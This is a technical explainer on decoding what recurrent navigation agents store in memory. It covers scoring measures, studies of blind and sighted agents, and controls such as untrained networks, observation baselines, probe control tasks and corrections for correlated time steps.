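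Small neural networks are more flexible still and can output a whole map, but a flexible decoder may compute some of what it outputs instead of reading it from the hidden state. If the hidden state contains a distance and a direction, a network can calculate coordinates from them, but the agent's policy may not be able to. In the agents that Dwivedi and colleagues studied, the policy is a single linear layer on top of the hidden state.

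The choice of decoder can change the result. In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, a small network was almost twice as accurate as a linear decoder, and the paper takes this as a sign that the model encodes its grid nonlinearly. But the linear decoder predicts which of five types a cell is from the activations and the cell's coordinates, joined into one input. For any given activations, such a decoder can divide the grid into at most five convex regions, one per type, so it can't reproduce scattered walls, however the model stores them. A linear decoder with separate weights for every cell would have been a fairer test.

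### Scoring a decoder

For a quantity such as distance, the usual score is

$$R^2 = 1 - \frac{\sum_t (y_t - \hat y_t)^2}{\sum_t (y_t - \bar y)^2}$$

where $\hat y_t$ is the prediction and $\bar y$ the average of the true values. A perfect decoder scores 1, and one that always guesses the average scores 0. Worse decoders score below 0.

Correlation is more lenient, because it measures only how closely predictions rise and fall with the true values. If every prediction is 5 metres too high, the correlation is still 1, while $R^2$ may be negative. A correlation of 0.45 means the predictions account for about 20% of the variance ($0.45^2$), even after the best possible shift and rescaling.

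For yes-or-no questions, accuracy is misleading when one answer is much more common than the other. The area under the curve (AUC) avoids this problem. It is the probability that the decoder gives a higher score to a randomly chosen "yes" case than to a randomly chosen "no" case, so guessing gives 0.5 however common each answer is.

For maps, researchers often use intersection over union (IoU). If $P$ is the set of cells that the decoder marks as free and $T$ the set that really is free, then

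$$\text{IoU} = \frac{|P \cap T|}{|P \cup T|}$$

Suppose a grid has 16 cells, 4 of them free, and a decoder marks 4 cells as free, 3 of them correctly. The marked cells and the free cells have 3 in common and cover 5 in total, so the IoU is 0.60. Balanced accuracy is the average of the accuracy on free cells and the accuracy on blocked cells. The table compares the decoder's map with two maps that need no information.

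| Decoded map | Accuracy | Balanced accuracy | IoU |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 cells marked free, 3 of them correctly | 88% | 83% | 0.60 |
| Every cell marked free | 25% | 50% | 0.25 |
| Every cell marked blocked | 75% | 50% | 0 |

Marking every cell as free gives an IoU equal to the share of cells that are free. In an open room that could be well over half, so an IoU is hard to interpret without a baseline.

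### Maps in the memory of blind agents

The best-known decoding study of a navigation agent is Wijmans and colleagues' 2023 work on blind agents. The agent starts each episode at a random place in a house and has to reach a point whose coordinates it is given relative to the start. It can move forward 25 centimetres, turn 10 degrees left or right, or stop. To succeed, it must stop within 20 centimetres of the goal in at most 2,000 steps.

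At each step, the agent receives the goal's coordinates, its own position and heading relative to the start, its previous action and a signal that it is getting close. It never observes walls. The simulator calculates the position by adding up the agent's movements, without noise, so the agent always has its position relative to the start and the goal. Recovering its current position from the hidden state would therefore prove nothing.

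The network is an LSTM with three layers of 512 units. Wijmans and colleagues trained it in 483 scanned buildings for about 2 billion steps, rewarding it for approaching and reaching the goal. In 18 new buildings, it reached the goal in 95.1% of episodes.

Its routes were less efficient. Success weighted by path length (SPL) compares the length $l_i$ of the agent's path in episode $i$ with the length $d_i$ of the shortest path, and gives failed episodes 0:

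$$\text{SPL} = \frac{1}{N} \sum_{i=1}^{N} S_i\, \frac{d_i}{\max(d_i, l_i)}$$

where $S_i$ is 1 for a success and 0 for a failure. The blind agents scored 62.9%. A simple program that walks straight towards the goal and follows any wall it hits scored 46%, even though the researchers told it which way round each obstacle was better.

The agents seem to keep to the walls to cope with an unknown building. A blind agent trained in a single house, with fixed coordinates, learned the shortest paths instead, but failed completely in other houses.

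A blind agent without memory almost never succeeds. To find out how much history the agent needs, Wijmans and colleagues rebuilt the hidden state from only the last $k$ observations. Performance kept improving until $k$ was about 1,000, by which time the agent has travelled 89 metres on average. This probably overstates how much history is needed, because the agent never trained with its history cut short, and agents trained with a fixed limit did better at the same $k$. But even with a limit of 256 steps, the longest the researchers could feasibly train, these agents did not match the agent with full memory.

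Wijmans and colleagues first trained a linear classifier to detect whether the agent's last action had led to a collision, and it was 98% accurate. They then refitted the classifier with a penalty on the absolute size of its weights, which pushes most of them to zero, and kept the 10 units with the largest weights. Using only these 10 of the 3,072 units, the classifier was still 96% accurate. On a two-dimensional plot, the activity of the 10 units formed four clusters: one for collisions, one for unobstructed forward moves and two for turns.

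The paper compares the 98% accuracy with 50% for random guessing. A tougher comparison would be the accuracy of always answering "no collision", which depends on how rare collisions are. Detecting a collision also takes only one step of memory. For a map, the network would also have to store where the collisions happened.

Wijmans and colleagues trained a decoder to draw an occupancy map, a grid seen from above that marks each cell as free or blocked, from the agent's memory at the end of an episode. The decoder converts this memory into a coarse 6 by 6 grid, then enlarges it in four stages to 96 by 96. Only predictions within 2.5 metres of the agent's path count. The test used 5,000 episodes in houses new to both the agent and the decoder.

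The average IoU was 32.5%, compared with 12.5% when using the memory of an untrained network moved along the same paths. If the decoded and true free areas are the same size, about 49% of each area overlaps with the other for the trained network and about 22% for the untrained one.

This is good evidence that training makes the layout of a house easier to recover from memory. But the maps are rough, and some of what they show comes from the decoder. When the agent had followed one wall, the decoder often correctly drew a second wall parallel to it, as in a corridor. It could do this because the training houses contained many corridors. Wijmans and colleagues acknowledge that the decoder must rely on such general patterns in buildings to fill in places the agent never visited. A decoder could also score reasonably well by recovering only the agent's path and drawing a strip of free space around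 it. Training another decoder on the path alone would show how much the memory adds beyond the path.

Some parts of the agent's path are harder to recover than others. Another decoder predicted where the agent had been up to 256 steps earlier. For positions 100 steps back, its average error was 1.0 metre, compared with 3.2 metres for a decoder given the memory from a different episode. Wijmans and colleagues labelled detours by hand in 216 episodes, counting any stretch where the path roughly formed a loop. Of these episodes, 62% contained at least one detour, and the average detour took 101 steps. The decoder made larger relative errors for positions on detours than for others. Wijmans and colleagues conclude that the agent forgets detours and keeps what matters for reaching its goal.

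The error measure may exaggerate this effect. It divides the error by the distance between the earlier position and the current one, and a loop brings the agent back close to where it was before. An error of 1 metre counts as 0.25 for a place 4 metres away but as 1 for a place 1 metre away. Another decoder, which drew all the visited places on one map, does not have this problem. In the paper's example, it was also less confident about the detour. So the conclusion is probably right, although a decoder trained mostly on direct stretches of path will tend to smooth out loops anyway.

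### Agents that can see

The same method gave no convincing map for agents with a depth camera, which measures the distance to every visible surface. Wijmans and colleagues applied it to an existing agent of this kind that navigates almost perfectly. Decoding from the untrained network's memory gave a higher IoU than decoding from the trained agent's (42.9% against 40.1%) but a lower balanced accuracy (53.1% against 61.8%).

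The two measures can disagree because a decoder can raise its IoU by marking too many cells as free. Suppose 43% of the cells are free. A decoder that has learned nothing and marks every cell as free gets an IoU of 43% and a balanced accuracy of 50%. A decoder that correctly identifies half of the free cells and 74% of the blocked ones gets a higher balanced accuracy, 62%, but a lower IoU, 37%. If something like this happened with the sighted agents, balanced accuracy is the better guide, and training did add a little information about the layout.

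Wijmans and colleagues conjecture that agents build maps only when the task has no easier solution. A sighted agent can see nearby obstacles and steer past them, whereas a blind one has to remember where they are. The researchers also suggest that a sighted agent could keep a sparser record, such as a network of connected places, and use its camera for the details. Both ideas are plausible, but the study does not test them. One test would be to train agents with progressively shorter camera ranges and see whether the decoded maps improve.

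Until someone does that, the blind agents are best seen as proof that reward alone can lead to a recoverable map. They don't show that ordinary navigation agents, most of which have cameras, usually build one.

Dwivedi and colleagues had already decoded the memory of sighted agents in 2022, using a framework called iSEE. The object-seeking agent receives a camera image and the type of object to look for, such as a bowl, but no information about its position. Its memory is a GRU with 512 units. One version processes the images with ResNet18, a standard image-recognition network pretrained on photographs, while the other uses a small network trained from scratch. At the checkpoint the researchers analysed, the first version found its object in 45.8% of episodes and the second in 12.4%.

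The researchers decoded the distance and direction to the object, whether it was visible, the distance and direction to the starting point, and the agent's earlier visits. For reachable space, they checked 36 points around the agent, at three distances in each of 12 directions.

Boosted trees predicted whether the better agent could reach the nearest point straight ahead with a correlation of 0.45 and an AUC of 0.75. This AUC means the trees would rank a reachable case above a blocked one three times out of four. Scores were clearly lower for the weaker agent and both untrained networks.

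Predictions were best for points in front of the agent and worst for points behind it. This suggests that much of the information comes from the current camera image, because a map in memory should also cover the places that the agent has just left. The better agent's hidden state also allowed the best predictions of whether it had visited a place before. That is stronger evidence of memory, since a single image can't provide the answer. (Dwivedi and colleagues also tested agents that navigate to a coordinate, but there even untrained networks allowed good predictions of reachable space.)

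The distance from the starting point was barely easier to decode from the trained object-seeking agents than from the untrained networks, and the direction to the starting point was no easier. The agents had little reason to track either, because the object could be anywhere in the room and the task never required them to return to the start.

### Which units the decoder relies on

Dwivedi and colleagues also ranked the units by their importance to the decoder, using SHAP values. These are based on a method from game theory for dividing a payoff fairly among players. Here the players are the units and the payoff is the decoder's prediction. The calculation starts from the average prediction, reveals the units' values one at a time, and records how much each one changes the prediction. A unit's SHAP value is its average effect over all possible orders:

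$$\phi_i = \frac{1}{M!} \sum_{R} \left[ f(P_i^R \cup \{i\}) - f(P_i^R) \right]$$

Here $M$ is the number of units, $P_i^R$ is the set of units that come before unit $i$ in order $R$, and $f(S)$ is the expected prediction when only the values of the units in $S$ are known.

Suppose a decoder with two units predicts the probability that the object is visible, and its average prediction is 0.5. Knowing only unit 1 raises the prediction to 0.7, knowing only unit 2 leaves it at 0.5, and knowing both raises it to 0.9. Unit 1 adds 0.2 if it comes first and 0.4 if it comes second, so its value is the average, 0.3. Unit 2 adds 0 if it comes first and 0.2 if it comes second, so its value is 0.1. The two values sum to 0.4, the full rise from 0.5 to 0.9.

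Calculating SHAP values by going through every possible order of 512 units is infeasible, but a faster algorithm gives exact values for tree models. Averaging each unit's absolute SHAP value over all test data then gives a ranking of the units by importance. In the better object-seeking agent, unit 10 was among the most important for predicting whether the object was visible, and its activity was high when the object was in view. Unit 402 was among the most important for predicting whether the space ahead was clear, and its activity was high when something blocked the way. For most variables, importance dropped sharply after the first few units.

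A unit that ranks highly is useful to the decoder but may not be useful to the agent. For an agent that navigates to a coordinate, the top-ranked unit for predicting distance from the start was almost constant, with a variance of $4.9 \times 10^{-9}$. Dwivedi and colleagues suggest that the trees may have combined it with units that encode distance to the goal. They also consider that the unit might vary by amounts too small to see on a plot. Trees could exploit such small differences, but the policy is much less likely to, because its linear layer would need an enormous weight to use them. Checking the variance of every highly ranked unit is quick and would catch cases like this.

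### Position in the foraging agents

Newer studies have tried decoding in a much larger environment, the foraging task of Simmons-Edler and colleagues, where the arena's layout changes every episode. A linear decoder could recover the agent's position there only when the agent had also been trained to predict it.

The training objective makes the hidden state suitable for decoding position, because a small output layer has to estimate the agent's coordinates from it. The more interesting questions are how far in time the position information extends and how many units carry it.

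Berg worked on this task with the same group, using agents with an LSTM of 512 units. Berg fitted a separate ridge decoder for each time shift, training it on the first 75% of several episodes and testing it on the last 25%. The agent trained without the position objective again had no clear position code. Decoding worked for agents trained with the objective, and worked best for one that had 90% of its weights pruned, meaning that the smallest weights were removed during training. Simmons-Edler and colleagues also found moderately better decoding in pruned networks. Pruning reduced the reward of these position-predicting agents by almost nothing.

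For the pruned agent, the error stayed below the baseline for up to about 100 steps into the past. Simmons-Edler and colleagues interpret their similar result as long-range memory, but another of Berg's results suggests a more modest interpretation. The decoder hardly beat the baseline when predicting the agent's displacement (how far and in what direction it had moved since the earlier time), except over the last 20 steps.

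An earlier position is the current position minus the displacement since then. If the decoder can't recover that displacement, its best prediction of the earlier position is roughly the current one. This prediction can beat the baseline even many steps back, because the agent often stays in the same part of the arena. Good decoding 50 steps back may therefore show only that the hidden state encodes the current position. A fairer baseline would use the decoded current position as the prediction for every earlier time.

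One decoder worked across many different arenas. This is possible because the agent always starts in the centre and the compass directions never change, so the same coordinates apply everywhere. For the same reason, the decoder gives no information about where the lakes or food are, so the result is evidence that the hidden state encodes the agent's position, but not that it contains a map.

To see how many units carry this code, Berg calculated each unit's contribution to the predicted $x$-coordinate as

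$$|A_{1i}|\, \sigma_i$$

where $A_{1i}$ is the unit's weight in the decoder and $\sigma_i$ the standard deviation of its activity. In the pruned agent, the 50 units with the largest contributions to both coordinates decoded position almost as well as all 512. The 50 with the smallest contributions did no better than chance. This test removes units from the decoder's input and leaves the agent itself untouched.

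A unit can contribute heavily to the decoder's output just by cancelling out another signal, so it is risky to call the top 50 "position units". In the two-unit network from the start of this section, the decoder has weights of 1 and −1, and the units' standard deviations are 3.2 and 3. The two units therefore contribute almost equally, although the second carries only hunger. Mapping the top units one by one would show which of them vary with position themselves.

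Berg also gave some agents ready-made grid-cell modules. In one design, a bump of activity moves across each module as the agent moves, at a speed that training can adjust. With no limits on the speeds, training raised them so far that the modules' activity lost any clear spatial pattern. In the designs Berg compared, the modules improved neither the agents' rewards nor the decoding of position from the LSTM, so the agents apparently did not need a position signal in that form.

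### When a decoder stops working

*Interruption-Aware Recurrent Reinforcement Learning for UAS Navigation Under Temporary Overrides* (2026) uses decoding to examine how a drone agent's memory can go wrong. The drone has to reach a destination in a square region 20 metres wide that contains ten other aircraft. Its policy has a 64-unit LSTM. The researchers fitted ridge decoders on 250 simulated flights and tested them on 250 others, using a score practically the same as $R^2$.

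The high scores for the drone's current position are weak evidence of memory, because its observations include its distances to the edges of the region, which determine that position. Scores for position and for the distance to the nearest aircraft were 0.72 to 0.84 for 10 steps earlier and 0.55 to 0.64 for 30 steps earlier. The paper describes this decline as a gradually fading memory, but the drone covers only 1.5 metres in 10 steps, so its current position is already a good estimate of the earlier one.

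The task does require memory, though. The drone receives information about its destination for 5 steps, then none for the next 40. A policy without memory levelled off at a success rate of about 10% with three other aircraft, while the recurrent policy learned to cope with ten.

When a pilot or safety system briefly takes over the steering, the LSTM keeps updating, but its observations result from manoeuvres it did not choose. To test the effect of this, the researchers simulated every flight twice from the same starting conditions, once with an interruption and once without. The decoders generally did worse after interruptions, with the largest and most consistent drops for the next action and for past quantities. Decoding of current quantities suffered less, probably because the drone could observe them again.

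When a decoder stops working, the information may be gone, or the network may now hold it in a different format. Fitting a new decoder to the interrupted flights helps distinguish these possibilities. If the new decoder does as well as the old one did on normal flights, only the format has changed. The study includes this comparison and a second measure that corrects the old decoder for the change in format, but most scores fell even with the correction.

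Flights with larger drops in decoding also failed more often. The researchers divided the interrupted flights into four groups by the size of the drop. In the group with the smallest drops, 39% of flights failed when the matching uninterrupted flight succeeded, compared with 54% in the group with the largest. The relationship remained after they controlled for position, heading and the nearest aircraft at the moment the drone regained control. This links decoding to behaviour more closely than a decoding score alone can, but it is still a correlation. The decoders are also linear, so some of the information that seems lost may still be there in a form that only a nonlinear decoder could recover.

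## Controls for untrained networks, current observations and correlated data

High decoding accuracy can be misleading. An untrained network with the same architecture might give the same score, or the variable might be readable from the agent's current observation, without any memory. The decoder might also have learned to compute the variable itself, rather than reading out something the agent had computed. Or the result might be due to chance, because time steps from one walk through a maze are correlated, and thousands of them contain much less evidence than the same number of independent samples. Each of these explanations can be tested with a control.

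### Untrained networks

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) is named after a 2009 experiment in which researchers scanned a dead salmon's brain while showing it photographs of people in social situations. They found spots in the brain that seemed to respond to the people's emotions. They had run many tests without correcting for multiple comparisons, as was common at the time. The paper reports a similar result for BERT, a language model, after replacing all its weights with random ones. A simple probe on the random network's activity still predicted better than chance whether a sentence from a film review was positive or negative.

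A probe can succeed even on an untrained network, because random weights scramble the input but rarely destroy the information in it, and a decoder can learn to undo some of the scrambling. The untrained control measures how much of a probe's success this explains. It runs the same architecture with random weights along the same trajectories and fits a new decoder to the resulting activity.

Dwivedi and colleagues applied this control to their coordinate-seeking agents, which receive a camera image plus the distance and direction to the target. Decoders could predict which points around the trained agents were reachable, in every direction, but surprisingly they could do so for the untrained networks too. Without the control, the decoders' success on the trained agents would have looked like evidence that the agents had learned about the space around them.

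To find the source of the information, the researchers removed one input at a time. When they replaced the position sensor's input with random noise, reachable space was easier to predict in front of the agent than outside its view, as one would expect if the information came from the image. When they replaced the image with zeros, reachable space was easier to predict behind the agent. Dwivedi and colleagues suggest that a change in the distance to the target means the agent has just moved, so the place behind it, where it was a step ago, must be reachable. This takes one step of memory, which an untrained recurrent layer already has because it mixes its previous state into the current one.

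With only the image available, training made no difference to predictions from the agent with the pretrained image network, but it helped the agent with the smaller image network encode the space directly ahead. The untrained version of the first agent kept its pretrained image network and had a random recurrent layer, while the untrained version of the second was random throughout. The second agent's disadvantage without training may therefore come from its image network rather than memory.

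If a probe scores equally well on trained and untrained networks, its score is no evidence of learning. Training may still have changed the network, for example by discarding visual information that the agent didn't need while making other information easier to read.

A fully random network is only one possible comparison. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* lists several others, which answer different questions about a navigation agent:

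- **Randomising one part.** Giving only the recurrent layer new weights shows what training that layer contributed, with the image network held fixed.
- **Using partly trained checkpoints.** These show whether the information appeared before or after the behaviour it is supposed to explain.
- **Rotating the activity.** Multiplying the hidden state by a random rotation matrix mixes all the units together. A ridge decoder makes the same predictions as before, but every single-unit heatmap changes. If the rotated units include just as many that look like place cells, the original units were nothing special.

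One random network is also too small a sample, so the control needs several random seeds. It also needs the same initialisation that training started from, because how long an untrained recurrent layer retains its input depends on the size of its initial weights.

### Place-like units without training

The same control applies to single units. Luo, Mok and Love (2024), in *The inevitability and superfluousness of cell types in spatial cognition*, looked for spatial cells in networks neither designed nor trained for navigation. They built a virtual laboratory and took pictures from 289 positions in a square area, facing 24 directions at each. They passed the pictures through standard image-recognition networks, which have no memory. Some of the networks were trained to name objects, and others had random weights.

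Many units met the criteria the researchers took from neuroscience for place cells, head-direction cells or border cells (which fire along walls). Most responded to a mixture of place, head direction and borders. Linear decoders could recover position, heading and distance to the nearest wall from every network, trained or not, with far less error than guessing.

Luo and colleagues then removed the units with the strongest spatial tuning and fitted new decoders to the rest. Decoding got only slightly worse, about as much as when they removed the same number of units at random. Removing the units with the largest decoder weights impaired decoding more. So the units that looked most like spatial cells did not carry most of the spatial information.

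The decoding test was fairly easy. In the main comparison, the decoders trained on a random 30% of the positions, so most test positions were next to a training position. For a position away from the edge, the chance that none of its eight neighbours was in the training set is about $0.7^8$, or 6%. Views from neighbouring positions look alike, so a decoder could do well by interpolating. Holding out a whole corner of the room would be a harder test.

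The journal eLife published *The inevitability and superfluousness of cell types in spatial cognition* with three reviews and an assessment that called the findings important but the evidence incomplete. One reviewer argued that a null hypothesis refutes nothing until someone shows that real neurons are no better tuned than the units in the null model, and the study did not make that comparison. The reviewer also thought that many of the units were probably responding to particular views. Only a small minority of units were tuned to place but not to heading, whereas such cells are common in rats. Another reviewer pointed out that spatial cells in rodents persist in the dark, when these networks would have no input.

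Luo and colleagues reply that they meant to offer a null hypothesis that anyone announcing a new cell type should have to rule out, not a model of the brain. The reviewers are right that this falls well short of showing that spatial cells are superfluous in animals. For artificial agents, however, the null hypothesis is easy to test, because anyone with the agent's code can create an untrained copy. The number of place-like units in a trained agent means little unless it is compared with the number in that copy. A more recent preprint, *Effective computations for hippocampal place cell phenomena in sparse untrained random networks*, applies the idea to the brain and argues that input connections that learn to carry information about place cannot easily explain much of what place cells do.

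### The current observation

Training can improve a position code without giving the agent any memory of where it has been. The agent may just have learned to make better use of what it sees now.

The inputs in the shortcut maze are distances to walls, which come close to giving the agent's position away. Take an open square room, 300 units wide, and an agent that faces north. Let $d_N$ and $d_E$ be its distances to the north and east walls. A unit with no memory could compute

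$$u = \max(0,\ 100 - d_N - d_E)$$

This unit is inactive on 94% of the floor. It becomes active near the north-east corner and peaks in the corner itself. On a heatmap it would look like a place cell, although it only adds two sensor readings. If the agent turned, the same sensors would point at other walls and the unit's field would move, but a recording would hardly show this if the agent nearly always entered the corner facing the same way.

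A baseline for this is a decoder that receives only the current observation $o_t$. Comparing its score with that of a decoder on the hidden state $h_t$ is a start, but it can miss memory. The hidden state may have dropped some visual detail while keeping something useful from earlier, and the two effects can cancel. It is better to give one decoder the observation and the other both the observation and the hidden state. The information that the hidden state adds is then

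$$G = H(x \mid o_t) - H(x \mid o_t, h_t)$$

where $H(x \mid \cdot)$ is the uncertainty about position $x$ that remains once the inputs are known. To estimate each term, one can average $-\log_2 q$ over the test data, where $q$ is the probability that the decoder gave to the true position. Suppose the task is to tell which quarter of the room the agent is in, so that the uncertainty is 2 bits at the outset. If 0.6 bits remain after seeing the observation and 0.4 after adding the hidden state, the observation provides 1.4 bits and memory only 0.2.

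The idea comes from research on language models. In *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020) measured how much more information BERT's activity contains about a word's part of speech than the word itself does. The word corresponds to the agent's current observation, and the rest of the sentence to the agent's history. They estimated this gain by comparing BERT with an ordinary word embedding (a fixed vector for each word), and found that it was positive in only five of 11 languages and never more than 9%. Most of what a probe finds in BERT about parts of speech is therefore available from the word alone.

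For several languages, including Basque, the estimated gain was below zero. The true gain cannot be negative, because BERT's activity also identifies the word, but the estimates depend on how well a decoder learned from limited data. Estimates for a navigation agent can be wrong in the same way when one decoder receives 36 inputs and the other 100, so a small difference in either direction may not mean anything.

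Comparing decoders fitted to the hidden state and to the current observation can overstate the agent's memory if the observation's decoder is too weak. When the agent can face any direction, working out coordinates from distances takes some geometry that a linear decoder cannot do. The hidden state comes after several nonlinear layers, which may already have done part of it, so a linear decoder could do better on the hidden state even if the agent had no memory. A much fairer baseline is a decoder fitted to the activity produced by running each observation through the trained network with the previous hidden state set to zero. This activity has passed through the same layers but reflects only the current observation.

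A more direct test uses places that look the same. In a plain rectangular room, an agent facing into the south-west corner can receive exactly the same distances as one facing into the north-east corner. No decoder can distinguish these cases using the observation alone, so any accuracy above 50% must come from memory. In a larger recording, researchers can search for pairs of time steps with nearly identical observations but different positions, then score the decoder only on those pairs.

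Another control is to blank the agent's input for 20 steps while moving it along a prescribed trajectory. Any position that remains decodable must then come from before the blackout or from some other input. The expected result depends on whether the agent receives its own actions as input. The shortcut agent's 36 inputs don't include them, so during the blackout it could retain its last visible position but could not track the moves the experimenter chose. The decoded position should then lag behind the true one, and comparing it with both the true position and the last visible one would reveal the lag. An agent that receives its previous action could keep the position up to date.

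Blanking gives a trained network an image of all zeros, which it may never have received before, and its hidden state may behave strangely as a result. The removal of sensors by Dwivedi and colleagues has the same drawback. A position code that survives the blackout is good evidence of memory, but if the code disappears, the unfamiliar input may have disrupted a memory that normally works. Including occasional blackouts in training would make a negative result easier to interpret, though it would also encourage the agent to develop the memory being tested.

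### What the decoder learned by itself

One reviewer of *The inevitability and superfluousness of cell types in spatial cognition* suspected that training decoders on position had in effect turned image-recognition networks into navigation systems. Luo and colleagues replied that linear decoders are a standard way to find out what a group of neurons encodes. The worry is more serious for flexible decoders, and language-model researchers have argued about it for years.

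Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, proposed a way to measure it. They studied ELMo, a language model built from LSTM layers, and trained probes to identify each word's part of speech from the model's activity. For the control task, they gave every word in the vocabulary a random label from the same set of 45 tags. "Cat" might always count as a verb and "run" always as a comma. A probe can learn such labels only by recognising each word and memorising its label. The selectivity of a probe is

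$$\text{selectivity} = \text{accuracy on the real task} - \text{accuracy on the control task}$$

High selectivity means that the probe could not have reached its score by memorising alone. The results show how little the accuracy on the real task reveals about this:

| Probe | Real task | Control task | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| Neural network, one hidden layer of 1,000 units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
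| Neural network, one hidden layer of 10 units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

The larger neural network scored 0.1 points higher than the linear probe on the real task and nearly 22 points higher on the control task. Shrinking its hidden layer to 10 units barely reduced accuracy. Training on fewer sentences or penalising large weights could also improve selectivity. Dropout, then the most popular way to constrain probes, did not consistently improve it.

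Selectivity can also change which layer looks best. On the real task, a linear probe did slightly better on ELMo's first layer than on its second (97.2% against 96.6%), but it was more selective on the second (31.4 against 26.0). Hewitt and Liang suggest that the first layer makes words easier to identify, which helps the probe on both the real and control tasks.

The same problem can arise for an agent in a maze that never changes. Suppose a decoder predicts from the hidden state whether there is a wall to the agent's left. The hidden state might encode the wall, or it might encode only the agent's position, with the decoder memorising which positions have a wall to their left. A control task would divide the floor into cells and assign each one a fixed, random yes or no label. If the decoder predicts the random labels as accurately as the real ones, its success doesn't show that the hidden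 state encodes walls.

For a fair comparison, the random labels should form patches about the same size as those of the real labels. Real walls run across many cells in a row, so their labels form large patches, which are easier to learn than labels that flip at random from cell to cell. The control also does not make sense for position itself. If a hidden state encodes position perfectly, a decoder can learn any labelling of the floor from it, so selectivity would be low because the code is good.

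*Probing via Prompting* (2022) found evidence of the second problem in language models. The argument for control tasks assumes that the network's activity can't contain the random labels, so any success must come from the probe. But when the researchers moved their probes from a trained model to a random one, accuracy on the control task dropped substantially, so some of that accuracy must have come from the trained model.

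Pimentel and colleagues object to the whole approach. They see no difference between a probe that learns the task and a probe that finds the information, since even a perfect learner can only use information that is there. For a variable $x$,

$$I(x; h) \ge H(x) - H_q(x \mid h)$$

where $I$ is the mutual information and $H_q$ is the average of $-\log_2 q$ for a particular decoder. Every decoder gives a lower bound, and a better decoder gives a tighter one. They therefore recommend using the best probe available, however complex. They also ask why a probe should lose marks for memorising, which is a large part of knowing a language.

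Pimentel and colleagues point out that BERT's activity is different for every sentence, so it contains exactly as much information about parts of speech as the sentence does, and we know this before running any probe. A hidden state likewise can't contain more information about the maze than the agent's past inputs do. Testing only whether the information is present therefore often measures the inputs more than the network. Pimentel and colleagues conclude that it is more useful to measure how easily the information can be extracted, but they leave open how to do it.

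*Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (2020) scores a probe by the number of bits needed to transmit the labels to someone who already has the network's activity. This description length reflects how hard the labels are to learn as well as the probe's final accuracy. A decoder that needs thousands of examples to find an agent's position gives a longer description than one that needs only a few, even if both end up equally accurate.

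The disagreement may be smaller in practice than in theory. *An information theoretic view on selecting linguistic probes* (2020) shows that selectivity and Pimentel and colleagues' gain have very similar errors when both use the same kind of score, so they should favour similar probes. Control tasks also remain in use. *Designing and Contextualising Probes for African Languages* (2025) uses one with random part-of-speech tags, and the survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) still presents selectivity as a baseline for probes.

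Instead of using control tasks, navigation researchers can often test a decoder on new layouts, which is a more convincing check for memorised floor plans than a selectivity score. Control tasks are most useful when the agent works in only one maze.

### Correlated time steps

An agent's position and most of its hidden state change little from one step to the next. Two slowly changing quantities can be correlated over long stretches by chance.

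The table shows two random walks. At each step, a coin toss moves the agent one cell forward or back along a corridor, and a separate toss raises or lowers a unit's activity by 1.

| Time step | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent's position | 0 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| Unit's activity | 0 | −1 | 0 | −1 | −2 | −3 | −2 | −3 |

The two series moved in the same direction in four of the seven steps, about what chance would produce. But one happened to drift up and the other down, so their correlation is −0.73. The usual significance test gives $p = 0.04$ because it treats the eight time points as independent observations.

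Longer recordings don't prevent false positives between random walks. The correlation between two independent walks has a standard deviation of about 0.49 however long they run, while the threshold for significance falls as the recording gets longer. Berg used this kind of test to compare the units of a foraging agent's LSTM with its built-in grid-cell modules. With 8,002 time steps, any correlation above 0.022 in size counted as significant. Berg calls this threshold very low. Nearly every pair of long, independent random walks would pass it.

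A real agent stays inside its arena, so its position does not drift without limit and more data does eventually help. A common approximation for the number of independent samples is

$$n_{\text{eff}} = n\, \frac{1 - \rho_x \rho_h}{1 + \rho_x \rho_h}$$

where $\rho_x$ and $\rho_h$ are the correlations of position and activity with their own values one step earlier. If both are 0.99, then 8,002 time steps are worth about 80 independent ones, and the threshold rises from 0.022 to 0.22. Testing many units makes matters worse. Even with independent time steps, comparing one variable with 512 units at the 5% level would produce about 26 false discoveries.

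A decoder can fit slow changes in more ways than a single correlation can. This flexibility led to the implausibly low errors at shifts of about 1,000 steps when Berg randomly assigned 75% of the time steps from a single episode to the training set.

Berg traced this to two properties of the data. Hidden states are very similar at neighbouring steps and quite different at distant ones, so each works as a rough timestamp. The agent's path is also continuous. With a random split, 94% of test steps have at least one immediate neighbour in the training set, so a decoder that uses hidden states as timestamps only has to fill in short gaps in the training path. The same method works for any time shift, because the path 1,000 steps later is just as continuous. A linear decoder is flexible enough to do this, since a weighted sum of 512 slowly varying signals can fit almost any slow path.

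To reduce the leak, Berg first trained one decoder on several episodes. A given timestamp then corresponds to a different position in each episode, which makes it much less useful to the decoder. The error rose as Berg added episodes, up to 30. But for shifts of about 1,000 steps, it was still lower than it should have been, so some of the leak remained.

The second remedy was to split each episode chronologically, training the decoder on the early part and testing it on the late part, so that it could no longer fill in gaps between training steps. For large shifts, the error now levelled off at about 10 tiles, which matches the agent's average displacement and is the error expected from a decoder with no information.

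A chronological split can still leak test data into training when the decoder predicts the agent's position at a different time step. If it predicts the position 100 steps ahead, the last hidden states in the training part are paired with positions from the test part. Leaving a gap between the two parts at least as long as the shift prevents this. The split can also be too strict, because hidden states may change during an episode for reasons unrelated to position, such as growing hunger. A decoder trained on the early part may then fail on the later part even though the position code is intact. Holding out whole episodes for testing avoids both problems if there are enough episodes.

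### Shifted and shuffled pairings

Even with a clean split, one needs to know what score to expect by chance. Randomly shuffling the positions across single time steps and refitting the decoder underestimates this score when the data change slowly, because the shuffle destroys the slow changes that produce chance correlations. The shuffled scores will all be close to zero, so almost any real score will look impressive by comparison.

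A better method keeps each series in its original order and breaks only the link between them. One can shift the whole position record by a large random number of steps, moving the part that runs off the end back to the beginning. Or one can pair the hidden states of one episode with the positions of another, as Wijmans and colleagues did in one of their baselines for the blind agents. Every mismatched pairing needs its own newly fitted decoder. If $b$ out of $B$ mismatched pairings score at least as well as the true one, then

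$$p = \frac{1 + b}{1 + B}$$

With 99 mismatched pairings, none of them as good as the true one, $p$ is 0.01.

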